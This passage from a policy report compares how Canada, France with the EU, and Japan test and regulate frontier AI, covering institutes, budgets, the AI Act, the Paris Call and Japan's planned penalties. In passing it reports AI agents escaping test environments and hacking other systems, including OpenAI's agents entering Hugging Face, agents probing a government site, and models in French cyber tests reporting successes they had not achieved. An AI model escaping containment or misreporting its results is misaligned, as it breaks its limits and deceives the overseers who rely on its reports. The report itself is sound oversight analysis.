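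Canada and Cohere had also signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, a voluntary declaration that France signed too. Scott (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, doubted that it could achieve much without the United States and China, and saw no clear way to enforce it.

### Borrowing Britain's testers

In May 2024, six months before the Canadian institute opened, Britain and Canada agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety. That institute later contributed to the British Alignment Project. On 13 October 2026 the two governments renewed the partnership. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) describes it as combining Canada's research strengths with British expertise in testing. Officials will share information about what frontier models can do, using Five Eyes intelligence channels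 for sensitive reports. They will also work on common technical standards and "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

The agreement makes sense for Canada, because warnings from British testers cost much less than a testing team of its own. But the warnings are second-hand, so Canada depends on what Britain can learn and share. The agreement came two days after news that Washington had lifted its hold on British testing, and during that hold Britain would have had little to pass on about the newest models. A company might also let the British test a model on condition that they keep the results private.

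### Canada on the five tests

| Test | Canada, December 2026 | Britain, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remit | Research covers severe risks; ministers stress privacy, children and cyberattacks | Testing of severe risks, including loss of control |
| Resources | $50 million over five years, and $50 million promised in June 2026 | £66 million in 2025–26, then £60 million a year, plus a share of £500 million |
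| Access | No regular early access that is publicly known | Early access to many models, by the companies' choice |
| Legal power | None over frontier models; a bill on chatbots | None over frontier models |
| Independence | Office inside the industry ministry; academics outside it; a state stake in Cohere | Inside the Cabinet Office |

Canada's institute differs most plainly from Britain's in its resources. Its original budget was $50 million over five years, or $10 million a year, which is less than a tenth of what the British institute receives at any likely exchange rate. The Cohere stake could cost 32 times that five-year budget. The $50 million came in a package for computing and adoption, so growth policy funded the institute, as it did in Britain. But British ministers had set up their testers before they wrote their growth plan, and by then the testers were too well known abroad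 to be a minor item in it.

Canada does better on one part of independence. Academics with CIFAR grants can publish without asking a minister and do not need a laboratory's goodwill to continue their work, but as a result they see less of what the laboratories are doing.

Defenders of the Canadian approach can say that it fits the country's size. Sean Mullin, who advised a former prime minister on the economy, told Forster that the United States and China were "in a league of their own" and that Canada belonged, at best, in the next tier. Such a country gains little from duplicating tests done in London and San Francisco, and Solomon had a point in 2025 when he said that national rules cannot fully contain AI. His argument is strongest against a detailed Canadian safety standard. It is weaker against a duty to report serious incidents, which the Act of 2022 contained in an early form. Such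 a duty would have been useful to Ottawa this autumn, when it had to learn from a private research firm that agents had been probing a government site.

Bengio agrees with Solomon that the problem is international. Scott notes that Bengio and Hinton had been calling for measures like those in the Paris Call, and had joined some 400 scientists in asking for an international AI regulator. But Bengio also wanted the national law that Solomon's government chose not to revive. A regulator would also go much further than a declaration that each signatory may interpret for itself. Solomon has not said whether the board he wants could compel a company to do anything.

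## France: national ambition under European law

Canada's AI bill died in Parliament, and Britain's never reached Parliament. France is already subject to the European Union's AI Act, which also applies in 26 other countries and allows fines of 3% of a frontier developer's worldwide turnover. In late 2023 the French government tried to keep strict rules for the most powerful models out of the Act.

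France launched its national AI strategy in 2018, at first to strengthen research. A second phase, from 2023 to 2025, cost the state €1.1 billion and aimed to spread AI through the economy. The Cour des comptes (2025), the national audit court, found that ministers began this phase without a prior evaluation and then, as public finances tightened, moved money to generative AI. In the foreword to the French government's *Le plan pour diffuser l’IA dans toutes les entreprises* (2025), the Prime Minister wrote that France meant to be one of the leaders in AI, and cited more than 1,000 AI startups and €2.7 billion of investment in 2024. Mistral was the company that mattered most to French policy on regulation.

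### Mistral and the rules for powerful models

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft sorted uses of AI by risk, so a system that screened job applicants would face strict duties and a spam filter almost none. The draft shared a weakness with the British white paper of 2023, in that it placed few duties on developers of general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament added duties for developers of foundation models to its version of the bill, and in June 2023 the Parliament began negotiating the final text with national governments.

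Mistral was then two months old. Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta had founded it in Paris, and by December investors valued it at about $2 billion. Cédric O, the French minister for digital affairs until 2022, advised the company and held shares in it, and he warned that the Act could kill it.

In November 2023 Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* disclosed a joint paper by the French, German and Italian governments. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. According to TechInformed, they argued that the risks lay "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself" and opposed "un-tested norms". Developers would publish each model's intended uses, technical information about it and the results of bias studies, according to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and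 Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*. A European body would draw up guidelines. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* adds that the rules would bind only the companies that signed up to them.

AI experts wrote to the German government on 28 November that dropping foundation models from the Act would make it a "historic failure". They had a good case because, as Ritchie later argued in Britain, only a model's developer can remove some of its dangers. The French worry was also reasonable. Legal costs are harder for a start-up to bear than for Google, and a Europe without its own developers would depend on American ones. Customers everywhere discovered the risk of such dependence in June 2026, when Washington shut off Anthropic's models.

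Negotiators settled the dispute on 8 December 2023 by separating the most powerful models from the rest.

| Question | Joint paper, November 2023 | AI Act, adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What the rules cover | Uses of AI | Uses of AI, and general-purpose models themselves |
| Form of the rules for models | Codes of conduct that bind signatories | Legal duties, which companies can meet by following a code of practice |
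| Information about models | Technical description, bias studies, intended uses | Technical documentation, a copyright policy, a summary of training data |
| Severe risks | Left to the codes | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security for the most powerful models |
| Penalties | None at first | Up to 3% of turnover, starting a year after the duties |

The three governments lost on the main point, because duties on models became law. But the Act puts the heavier duties only on models above a high threshold of computing power, and at the time observers thought only OpenAI's GPT-4 and perhaps Google's Gemini passed it. The Parliament's version would have required every developer of a foundation model to assess and reduce risks. The Act also exempts developers of open models from some of the paperwork, unless their models are among the most powerful. The code and the delayed fines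 resemble what the joint paper proposed.

Three days after the deal on the AI Act, Macron complained that Europe risked regulating things it would no longer produce or invent. France was among the last governments to accept the text, in February 2024. Later that month Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment. Some members of the European Parliament protested that France had defended Mistral as a European champion while the company was negotiating with Microsoft.

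No public document shows that Mistral wrote the French position. But its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly in the same month that the law should regulate applications, not models, and Macron gave the economic reason for the position. In Britain, by contrast, no company is known to have asked for Labour's delay.

### The summit as an investment fair

On 9 February 2025, the evening before the Paris summit opened, Macron announced €109 billion of pledges for AI in France, mostly for data centres. The largest came from the United Arab Emirates, which planned to spend €30–50 billion on a campus, and from the Canadian investment firm Brookfield, which offered €20 billion. Macron said the total was equivalent, for a country of France's size, to Stargate, the $500 billion American project that OpenAI and its partners had announced in January. He advertised France's nuclear electricity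 to investors with the slogan "plug, baby, plug".

The pledges came to about a hundred times what the state had spent on the second phase of its strategy. Investors could slow or cancel them, as they could with the American money that came with Britain's Tech Prosperity Deal. Most of the largest investors were also foreign, so the computers they paid for would be in France but not necessarily under French control.

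The organisers had renamed the series the AI Action Summit and made safety one of several subjects, alongside jobs, culture, AI in the public interest and global governance. The signatories at Seoul had promised to publish their safety frameworks by this meeting, but some, including France's national champion, Mistral, had not. Britain refused to sign the closing statement, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the event a missed opportunity.

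European officials moved in the same direction in Paris. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, and on the summit's second day the Commission said it would withdraw a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI. Ministers who wanted to attract data centres had good reason to avoid a summit about catastrophic risks, although the organisers never gave that as their reason for changing the agenda.

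### INESIA

France created a testing body for the occasion, the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA), which Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI, announced on 31 January 2025. The government dossier *Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle* (2025) called it a first in Europe, although Britain already had such a body.

INESIA brings together existing organisations (Campus France, *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs*, 2025). ANSSI is the national cybersecurity agency, and Inria is the public research institute for computer science. PEReN's data specialists help state regulators examine digital platforms. LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory, has worked on AI for more than 15 years and carried out more than 1,500 evaluations, according to LNE (2025). Most were of the kind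 a buyer needs, on systems for language, images or robots.

The government created no new legal entity, so the scientists still work for their own organisations. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which serves the Prime Minister, steers them jointly with the economy ministry's Directorate General for Enterprises, which promotes French industry. Britain similarly mixed security work with promoting industry until Burnham broke up DSIT in July 2026, but in France a security body at least shares control. Chappaz justified the institute at its launch by the need for trust, according to Indiplomacy, and LNE called that trust fundamental to widespread adoption.

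INESIA has no separate budget or staff total comparable with the British institute's. The nearest figure is €13.5 million for a related research programme on how to evaluate the safety and reliability of AI, which Inria launched in September 2026, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). The money comes from France 2030, the state's investment plan for new industries, so in France too the growth budget pays for safety research. The whole sum is less than a quarter of the British institute's annual funding. The 2026 state budget also created 18 posts at the SGDSN while cutting 25 at three other bodies, according to the Sénat, the upper house of the French Parliament. The SGDSN has many duties besides AI, and few of those posts may have gone to testing.

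The institute presented its work at a public meeting on 7 December 2026, 22 months after its foundation. The British institute had taken six months to publish its first full round of results. ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA* lists four subjects:

- cyberattacks, where testers measure how far a model can contribute to an attack on a computer system;
- AI agents;
- chemical and biological dangers, where they measure what sensitive knowledge models share;
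- manipulation of information, where they examine how models treat competing accounts in public debate.

The list does not include loss of control as a separate subject. Work on agents could cover it, but ANSSI describes the agent tests in the same words as the cyber tests, as measuring how much a model helps with an attack.

The same day, ANSSI, Inria and PEReN published a technical report on cybersecurity. They tested models on the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, and on a replica of a road tunnel, where the models took control of the fans. A tunnel is a useful test because an attack on it could hurt people directly. Boero (2026) wrote in *L'ANSSI a confié un tunnel routier et le noyau Linux* that the models impressed as often as they stumbled and still reported successes they had not achieved.

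For 2027 the institute plans better methods, closer work with foreign institutes and "sovereign" French skills in attacking models to find their weaknesses. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) interprets the meeting as an attempt by France, which is far behind the United States and China in building models, to gain influence over AI safety. Liz Kendall had reasoned the same way about Britain in April, but she could point to early tests of Mythos. No American laboratory is publicly known to have given INESIA a frontier model before release.

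### What European law allows

France's legal position is much stronger than its testing capacity. The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Since 2 August 2025 these companies have had to keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on their models, respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training data.

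The Act places heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 calculations (a one followed by 25 zeros), and the Commission can add others. The developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold. It must then test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

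These duties are broad, so the Commission had independent experts write a code of practice, published in July 2025, to spell them out. The safety chapter names four risks that developers must always consider: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers that sign must set out in advance how they will judge whether a risk is acceptable, and give the Commission a report on each model around the time of its launch.

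Signing the code is voluntary, but the legal duties apply either way, and a company that refuses must prove its compliance by other means. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Cohere and Mistral all signed. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta refused the whole code, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories. Mistral signed even though, a week before the code appeared, it had joined an open letter from European businesses asking for a two-year pause in the main duties.

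The Commission could not impose fines under these rules for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from a developer. If these are inadequate, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model, including its source code. It can then tell the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

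The British institute has none of these powers, though the powers are limited. The EU does not license models before release, and the Commission has no automatic right to test each one first. The Act would also not apply to a model that a company offered only to American customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1 in September.

The Commission may soon make its first serious use of these powers. The Next Web reported that by mid-October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month. Both had disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. If they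 are right, the Act, like the British institute's tests, does not cover what happens inside the laboratories before a launch.

### The digital omnibus

France has since helped to delay other parts of the Act. At a summit in Berlin on 18 November 2025, the French and German governments called for a 12-month delay to the rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit and policing. The next day the Commission proposed a longer delay in its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The deadline for most of these uses would move from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and the deadline for AI built into products such as medical devices would move from August 2027 to August 2028.

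The Commission must have drafted the package well before the Berlin summit, so the French and German request supported a decision it had already largely made. The official reason, that technical standards were not ready, was true. Governments and businesses also argued that the rules would hurt European competitiveness.

The omnibus did not change the timetable for frontier models, and the Commission gained its powers over them on the original date. The delay therefore affected protection from everyday harms, such as a biased system rejecting a job applicant, more than the control of severe risks. In Canada and Britain, by contrast, ministers dealt with everyday harms first. Cost may be one reason for the EU's choice, since many thousands of European businesses use AI in ways classified as high-risk under the Act, while only a few companies, mostly American, build the most powerful models.

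French MPs have been slow to pass a related cybersecurity law, on which companies' new security duties depended. When Macron devoted an entire defence council to AI on 14 October 2026, the National Assembly had still not debated the law in full session (Loupia, 2026, *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace*). The EU's deadline had passed almost two years earlier. Some in Paris wanted firmer rules. *Révolution des technologies de l’intelligence artificielle à l’horizon 2035* (Barichella, 2026), a study for the think tank Institut Jacques Delors, called for regulation and limits that would keep people in control of AI.

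### The Paris Call

On 21 September 2026 more than 20 leaders, including those of Germany, Spain and Canada, called for human control of the most advanced AI, safety tests before release and independent evaluation. France, Britain and Japan did not sign. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* cautioned that not signing did not mean opposing the principle, and reported that the French minister for AI had made no comment. Macron hosted his own declaration seven weeks later.

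About 50 people, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Amodei, took part in Macron's meeting at the Élysée Palace on 9 November, in person or by video. Macron wanted independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts after serious incidents and accountability for developers, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. The resulting text, published that evening in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), covers loss of control alongside cyberattacks and weapons. The closing statement of Macron's 2025 summit had covered none of these.

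In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), as published on Government.nl, developers promise to disclose their models' abilities, limitations and known risks, and to build in ways to shut a model down, "including during training and internal use". The shutdown promise is the most useful in the text because it covers training and internal use, which the research exemption may put beyond the AI Act. Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers, and the signatories will publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a common format. Governments also recognise a need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, 21 months after the Commission abandoned its directive on liability.

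The promise on outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in keeping with their existing practices, so a company that refuses outside testers today can continue to do so.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain as signatories on the first day. By the next day, the Dutch government's list also included Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The companies that signed included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere and Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents had entered in July. Scott Bessent, the American Treasury Secretary, joined the discussion, but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris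 Call*).

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticised the declaration as weak. It sets no common limits on risk, no deadlines and no penalties for signatories that ignore it. But the AI Act already makes several of the promises compulsory for companies that sell in Europe, including Google, whether or not they sign. The Paris Call adds most in Britain, Canada and Japan, where no comparable law applies to frontier developers.

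### French capacity and European power

| Test | The French state | The European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Remit | Cyberattacks, agents, chemical and biological knowledge, manipulation of information | Severe risks from general-purpose models, including loss of control |
| Resources | No separate INESIA budget made public; €13.5 million for Inria's research programme | The Commission's AI Office, and outside experts it can appoint |
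| Access | No early access publicly known | Can require access to models offered in the EU |
| Legal power | None of its own over frontier models | Documents, evaluations, restrictions, withdrawal and fines |
| Independence | Security secretariat and economy ministry in joint charge; the state owns part of Mistral | The Commission also promotes European AI |

France is ahead of Britain and Canada on legal power only because of the EU. The AI Act gives supervision of general-purpose models to the Commission, so a French minister worried about a model would have to persuade Brussels to act. EU lawmaking also stopped French ministers from removing the rules in 2023 for Mistral's sake. A government that makes laws alone can drop a bill when a favoured company objects, if its own parliament lets it, but France needed the agreement of the European Parliament, which had no particular reason to protect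 a company in Paris.

The Commission also faces economic pressure. Von der Leyen wants a large European AI industry, and the United States has already suspended a technology deal with Britain over digital rules that affected American companies. A large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic could provoke a similar response. The Commission has not yet had to choose between enforcement and these economic interests, because it has not fined any developer under these rules.

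France's main conflict of interest involves Mistral. Bpifrance, the state investment bank, holds shares in the company, and the government is becoming a larger customer for French models. In June 2026 it barred officials from using tools such as ChatGPT and required them to use a French model, according to *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* (Imperatrice, 2026). The announcement came four days after the US government's order against Anthropic, though ministers had presumably planned it earlier. The policy makes France less dependent on the American laboratories than Britain, which uses their models in public services. It also means that a bad test result for Mistral would embarrass Bpifrance as a shareholder, the government as a customer, and the ministry that helps to steer the testers.

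Legal powers are of limited use without people who can check what a company says. If the Commission investigates how agents escaped from OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests, it will need specialists who can use technical records to reconstruct what the agents did. INESIA says its work supports the application of the Act, and it lists diagnosing incidents among its aims for 2027.

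## Japan: a promotion law and a coordinating institute

Japan has a national AI law, which Britain and Canada lack. Its parliament, the Diet, passed the law in May 2025 to promote the technology and included no penalties. By November 2026 the government was planning to add penalties, partly because some companies had declined to cooperate with its inquiries.

### The Hiroshima AI Process

Japan chaired the G7 in 2023 and used the role to start the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of talks on common rules for advanced AI. The group's leaders agreed to the talks in May, and on 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit, the G7 published guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced systems. The code's eleven points include testing for dangers before and after release, publishing what systems can and cannot do, sharing information about incidents,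 protecting models from theft and helping people recognise AI-made content.

A reporting scheme followed in March 2025, according to an overview by Japan's AI Safety Institute, J-AISI (2026). Developers fill in a questionnaire about how they apply the code, and the OECD, which runs the scheme, publishes the answers. The common format makes it easier to compare companies than the separate safety frameworks they promised at Seoul do. But nobody can penalise a company that stays out or answers vaguely.

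The process gave Japan a leading part in AI diplomacy, and in May 2024 Japan formed a "Friends Group" to bring in more countries. Japan's standing rested on voluntary rules for companies, and officials later built their domestic policy on the same rules.

### An institute inside an industry agency

Fumio Kishida, then Prime Minister, announced J-AISI in December 2023, and it opened the following February (J-AISI (2025)). Its secretariat sits in the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which answers to the economy ministry and the Digital Agency and has since become the Innovation Platform Agency. Twelve ministries and agencies, including those responsible for policing, defence and agriculture, take part alongside the IPA and four research organisations. A council led by Japan's Cabinet Office reviews government policy on AI safety.

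J-AISI has three jobs. It supports the government by studying evaluation methods and drafting standards, connects Japanese companies with researchers, and represents Japan in the international network of institutes. Its main products are guides that explain to businesses how to red-team a system, what to check in an evaluation, how to respond to an incident, how to manage data, and how to appoint a chief AI officer. A working group drawn mostly from private companies applies these methods in fields such as healthcare and robotics. This is close to the market-building work that Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the British institute to take on.

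Partner organisations do much of the technical research. J-AISI (2025) lists projects at the National Institute of Informatics on safety datasets for language models, a large experiment with human evaluators, and automated attacks over several turns of conversation. The informatics institute also helps build fully open Japanese language models.

The OECD describes J-AISI as a national hub for the technical assessment of advanced AI systems, though this may be more an ambition than a description of its current work. J-AISI's overview of July 2026 mentions no test of an unreleased American model, the work for which the British institute is best known. In October 2025 Anthropic signed a memorandum of cooperation with J-AISI on evaluation methods, which promised shared expertise but did not publicly commit the company to early access. Ministers have reportedly wanted since late 2025 to enlarge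 J-AISI along the lines of the British institute. The overview gives no headcount or budget, so outsiders cannot easily check their progress.

### How ministers came to prefer promotion

In early 2024 the Japanese government signalled a preference for strong regulation, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. That May, officials in the AI戦略チーム discussed when binding law would be justified in *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024), which includes a section on developers of high-risk systems.

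A panel of experts then met seven times and heard from 15 researchers, businesses and others. By December it had settled on a much lighter approach, described in Jiji Press' *AI事業者協力へ法整備 司令塔機能強化、国家戦略も* (2024). The panel warned that excessive regulation could obstruct innovation, and wanted legal rules only where companies could not be expected to act voluntarily. It made an exception for serious incidents. The government would need to find the cause, so the panel wanted a legal basis for asking companies in Japan and abroad for information. Shigeru Ishiba, then Prime Minister, told ministers to bring a bill to the Diet early.

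The panel published its conclusions in February 2025 as *中間とりまとめ* (AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会, 2025). A summary by AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会 cites as background that many people were anxious about AI and that Japan was developing and using it less than other countries. The Cabinet Office repeated both points when it explained why Japan needed a law. Ministers hoped that a law would reassure the public and so increase the use of AI, which was the same reasoning their British and Canadian counterparts had used.

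Japan has therefore officially stated its economic motive, as Britain did in its 2023 white paper. Unlike Labour, Japanese ministers also had an agreed text, and they passed it.

### What the Act contains

The Diet approved the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act* calls it "innovation-first", and the official English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), supports that description. Article 1 gives the purpose as promoting AI research and use to improve people's lives and develop the economy. Under Article 3, Japan is to keep its own ability to develop AI and make its industry more competitive internationally, partly for national security.

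The fourth paragraph of Article 3 covers risk and lists the harms as crime, leaks of personal information, copyright infringement and other damage to people's daily lives and rights. The Act does not mention weapons or loss of control.

Article 7 applies to any business that develops or provides AI products or uses AI in its work. These businesses must cooperate with government measures. They must also try to become more efficient and create new industries "through active utilization" of AI. Japanese companies thus have a statutory duty to try to adopt the technology, but a company that ignores either duty faces no penalty.

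Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines in line with international norms. The expert panel had meant the G7's Hiroshima rules by "international norms", so Japanese law now refers indirectly to this voluntary code, which is still not binding.

Article 16 comes closest to oversight. It requires the government to collect information on AI trends and analyse cases in which improper development or use of AI violated people's rights. The government can then give companies guidance and advice and take "other necessary measures". The article gives officials no express power to demand a document, enter an office or order a change. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* records that, according to discussions in the Diet, the Act should also apply to foreign companies. In practice, the government could ask OpenAI or Anthropic for help in the same way as a domestic firm, and any of them could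 refuse.

The Act does more to organise the government than to regulate companies. Articles 19 to 25 establish an AI Strategic Headquarters chaired by the Prime Minister, with the Chief Cabinet Secretary and the minister for AI strategy as deputies and every other minister as a member. Britain got a Cabinet committee on AI under its Prime Minister only in late 2026. The headquarters drafts an AI Basic Plan, which the Cabinet must approve. A supplementary article, which became important within 18 months, requires the government to review the Act in light of international trends and take any measures it finds necessary.

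### The Basic Plan and the money

The government adopted the first Basic Plan in December 2025, under Sanae Takaichi, who had succeeded Ishiba. It wanted to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, and it presented trustworthy AI as the way to do so. The government was treating safety as a selling point, much as Rishi Sunak did in 2023.

The ruling Liberal Democratic Party (自由民主党) went further in its *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* of May 2026. It proposed shifting the debate from whether regulation should be strict or loose to "designing trust", and moving from "sovereign AI" to a broader idea of AI sovereignty.

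Japan spends far more public money on supporting industry than on testing AI. In November 2024 Ishiba's government announced more than ¥10 trillion (about US$63 billion) of support for chips and AI by fiscal year 2030, in subsidies, investments and loan guarantees. Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 to make the most advanced chips in Hokkaido, has been one of the largest recipients. J-AISI has no published budget, so a ratio like Britain's can't be calculated. A rough comparison is possible with the emergency cybersecurity package that Takaichi's government announced in November 2026. *Japan Unveils Cybersecurity Package to Combat AI-Assisted Attacks* (Ofonagoro, 2026) puts its value at $63 million, about a thousandth of the support for chips and AI. As with the British figures, the gap is only a loose guide to priorities.

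### New abilities and an American order

Anthropic's Mythos, the hacking model that the British institute tested in April 2026, led Japan to revise its plan after only six months. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reported that officials drafted the revision with Mythos in mind and proposed closer cooperation with foreign government agencies and AI developers on misuse. 오 (2026), in *AI 해킹 시대"...日정부, '사이버 방어' 전면 재정비 나섰다*, described a plan for a government system to verify what AI models can do. In response to the threat of AI-enabled cyberattacks, ministers now wanted testing as well as guidance.

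The Japan Association of New Economy (新経済連盟), a business federation, complained in *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見* (2026) that the public had less than a week to comment on the government's draft AI Basic Plan. It asked for about a month, and noted that it had made the same complaint about the guidelines on appropriate AI development and use. Japan can write flexible rules quickly partly because short consultations give few people the chance to object.

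The American export order of 12 June cut off access to Anthropic's newest models in Japan, as it did everywhere else. *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, before the order ended, Sakana AI in Tokyo and a company in Beijing each launched a model offered as an alternative to the banned ones. Britain had no comparable domestic model. But a Japanese rival to Mythos would pose the same danger, and J-AISI would be the obvious body to examine it.

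On 25 November Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026) that the government would write into its three main national security documents the aim of ranking behind only the United States and China in AI. Japan would also try to rely less on other countries for AI, and would invest heavily in self-driving vehicles and "physical AI", meaning AI that controls machines such as robots. Officials also wanted a technological advantage that would make Japan indispensable to other countries. British ministers have the same aim, but Japan starts from a stronger position because its companies already supply much of the equipment and many of the materials that chip factories need. The Japanese government is not known to have used that position to obtain early access to an AI model.

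### The turn to penalties

The government was still writing soft rules in August 2026. Its draft on AI and intellectual property, which would not be legally binding, urged developers to disclose how they collect training data, according to Japan Today's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement*.

In October the Chief Cabinet Secretary called for a review of AI law because of the risks from the most capable models. A working group under the government's AI strategy panel began meeting on 28 October. In early November a wave of cyberattacks led ministers to announce an emergency cybersecurity package that included AI and cyber rescue teams (ABC News, *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks*, 2026). On 11 November officials showed the working group a first draft of binding duties (日本時事新聞, *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案*,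 2026).

A fuller outline followed a week later. 日本時事新聞, a small news site that worked from government papers, published the most detailed account, *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026). Officials admitted in the outline that they had made inquiries under Article 16 and that some companies had not cooperated. They did not identify the companies or the inquiries, so the refusals may not have come from frontier developers. Still, this is rare official evidence of how companies respond to a duty to cooperate when breaking it has no consequences.

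The outline covers powerful models that people could misuse for cyberattacks or terrorism with chemical, biological or nuclear materials, and models that might behave unexpectedly and cause serious disruption. On 29 November Sina's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), relaying the Japanese agency Kyodo, listed loss of control among the threats the bill addresses. Providers of such models would have to take safety measures and report serious harm. Officials could demand further information, recommend changes and issue orders.

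The working group saw no need to change the government's basic policy of promoting AI and improving competitiveness, and considered it inappropriate to regulate AI development and use as such. It therefore chose what it called indirect penalties. A company would not break the law merely by having poor safeguards. Officials would first have to notice the problem and recommend a remedy, then issue an order if the company did nothing, and could seek a penalty only if it disobeyed the order. This protects companies from punishment over vague standards, but the process could take a long time while a dangerous model remained in use.

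*Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) describes the proposed penalties, which the outline of 18 November had left open. Companies that disobeyed an order could pay up to ¥100 million (about $628,000), and individuals could go to prison for up to a year. The government could inspect premises and publicly name companies that did not comply. J-AISI would assess models' abilities and safeguards. Providers of models with offensive hacking skills would have to verify their users and refuse requests that amount to attacks.

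The fine is small for the companies concerned, lower than the $1 million maximum in California's law and far below the European Union's 3% of worldwide turnover. A company's managers in Tokyo may care more about the threat of prison, and its Japanese customers about the publicity.

### What the companies asked for

Six companies gave their views to the working group on 11 November. Anthropic's Japanese arm told officials that voluntary action by developers was not enough. It supported clear rules for frontier developers alone, with government supervision, and suggested binding duties to report serious incidents and publish a risk report every six months. It also wanted one evaluation and one report to satisfy several countries, and proposed that reports under the Hiroshima process should count towards the legal duty. The voluntary code would gain some legal effect if countries agreed to this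 proposal.

Google asked officials to avoid a rigid approach and any duties before a model's release. It wanted incident reports limited to cases such as those that had caused serious damage in Japan. That limit would exclude near-miss reports, which British ministers are considering.

SB Intuitions, a SoftBank company that builds Japanese language models, asked officials to protect trade secrets and pointed out that domestic companies would carry the burden alone if the rules did not cover services run from abroad. Its interests as a national champion supported stronger oversight of foreign laboratories. Mistral's interests had led France to resist stronger oversight in 2023, when the proposed European duties would have fallen on Mistral.

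The working group agreed with SB Intuitions on this point. The rules would cover any foreign service that people in Japan use "to a certain extent", though businesses that only build on someone else's model would probably have lighter duties. Faisal expects the rules to apply to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek.

### Japan on the five tests

| Test | Under the 2025 Act | If the planned bill passes |
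|---|---|---|
| Remit | J-AISI's guides are mostly for businesses; the Act does not mention weapons or loss of control | Adds cyberattacks, weapons and unexpected AI behaviour |
| Resources | No published headcount or budget in J-AISI's 2026 overview | Larger role for J-AISI; no sum reported |
| Access | No test of an unreleased American model publicly known | Technical assessments by J-AISI; no reported duty to submit models before release |
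| Legal power | Inquiries, guidance and advice | Compulsory reports, inspections, orders and penalties |
| Independence | Secretariat in an agency under the economy ministry | No change reported |

J-AISI's independence is limited in other ways too. Its executive director, Akiko Murakami, is also group chief data officer of the insurer Sompo Holdings. This is a milder conflict than a post at an AI laboratory would be, because an insurer mainly uses AI models. She also sits on the government's AI strategy panel. The minutes of its first meeting, the Japanese Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第１回） 議事概要* (2025), list her alongside a co-founder of Sakana AI and executives from Sony and NEC. Companies, testers and lawyers thus discuss the rules together on the panel, and companies that may have to obey those rules help to shape them.

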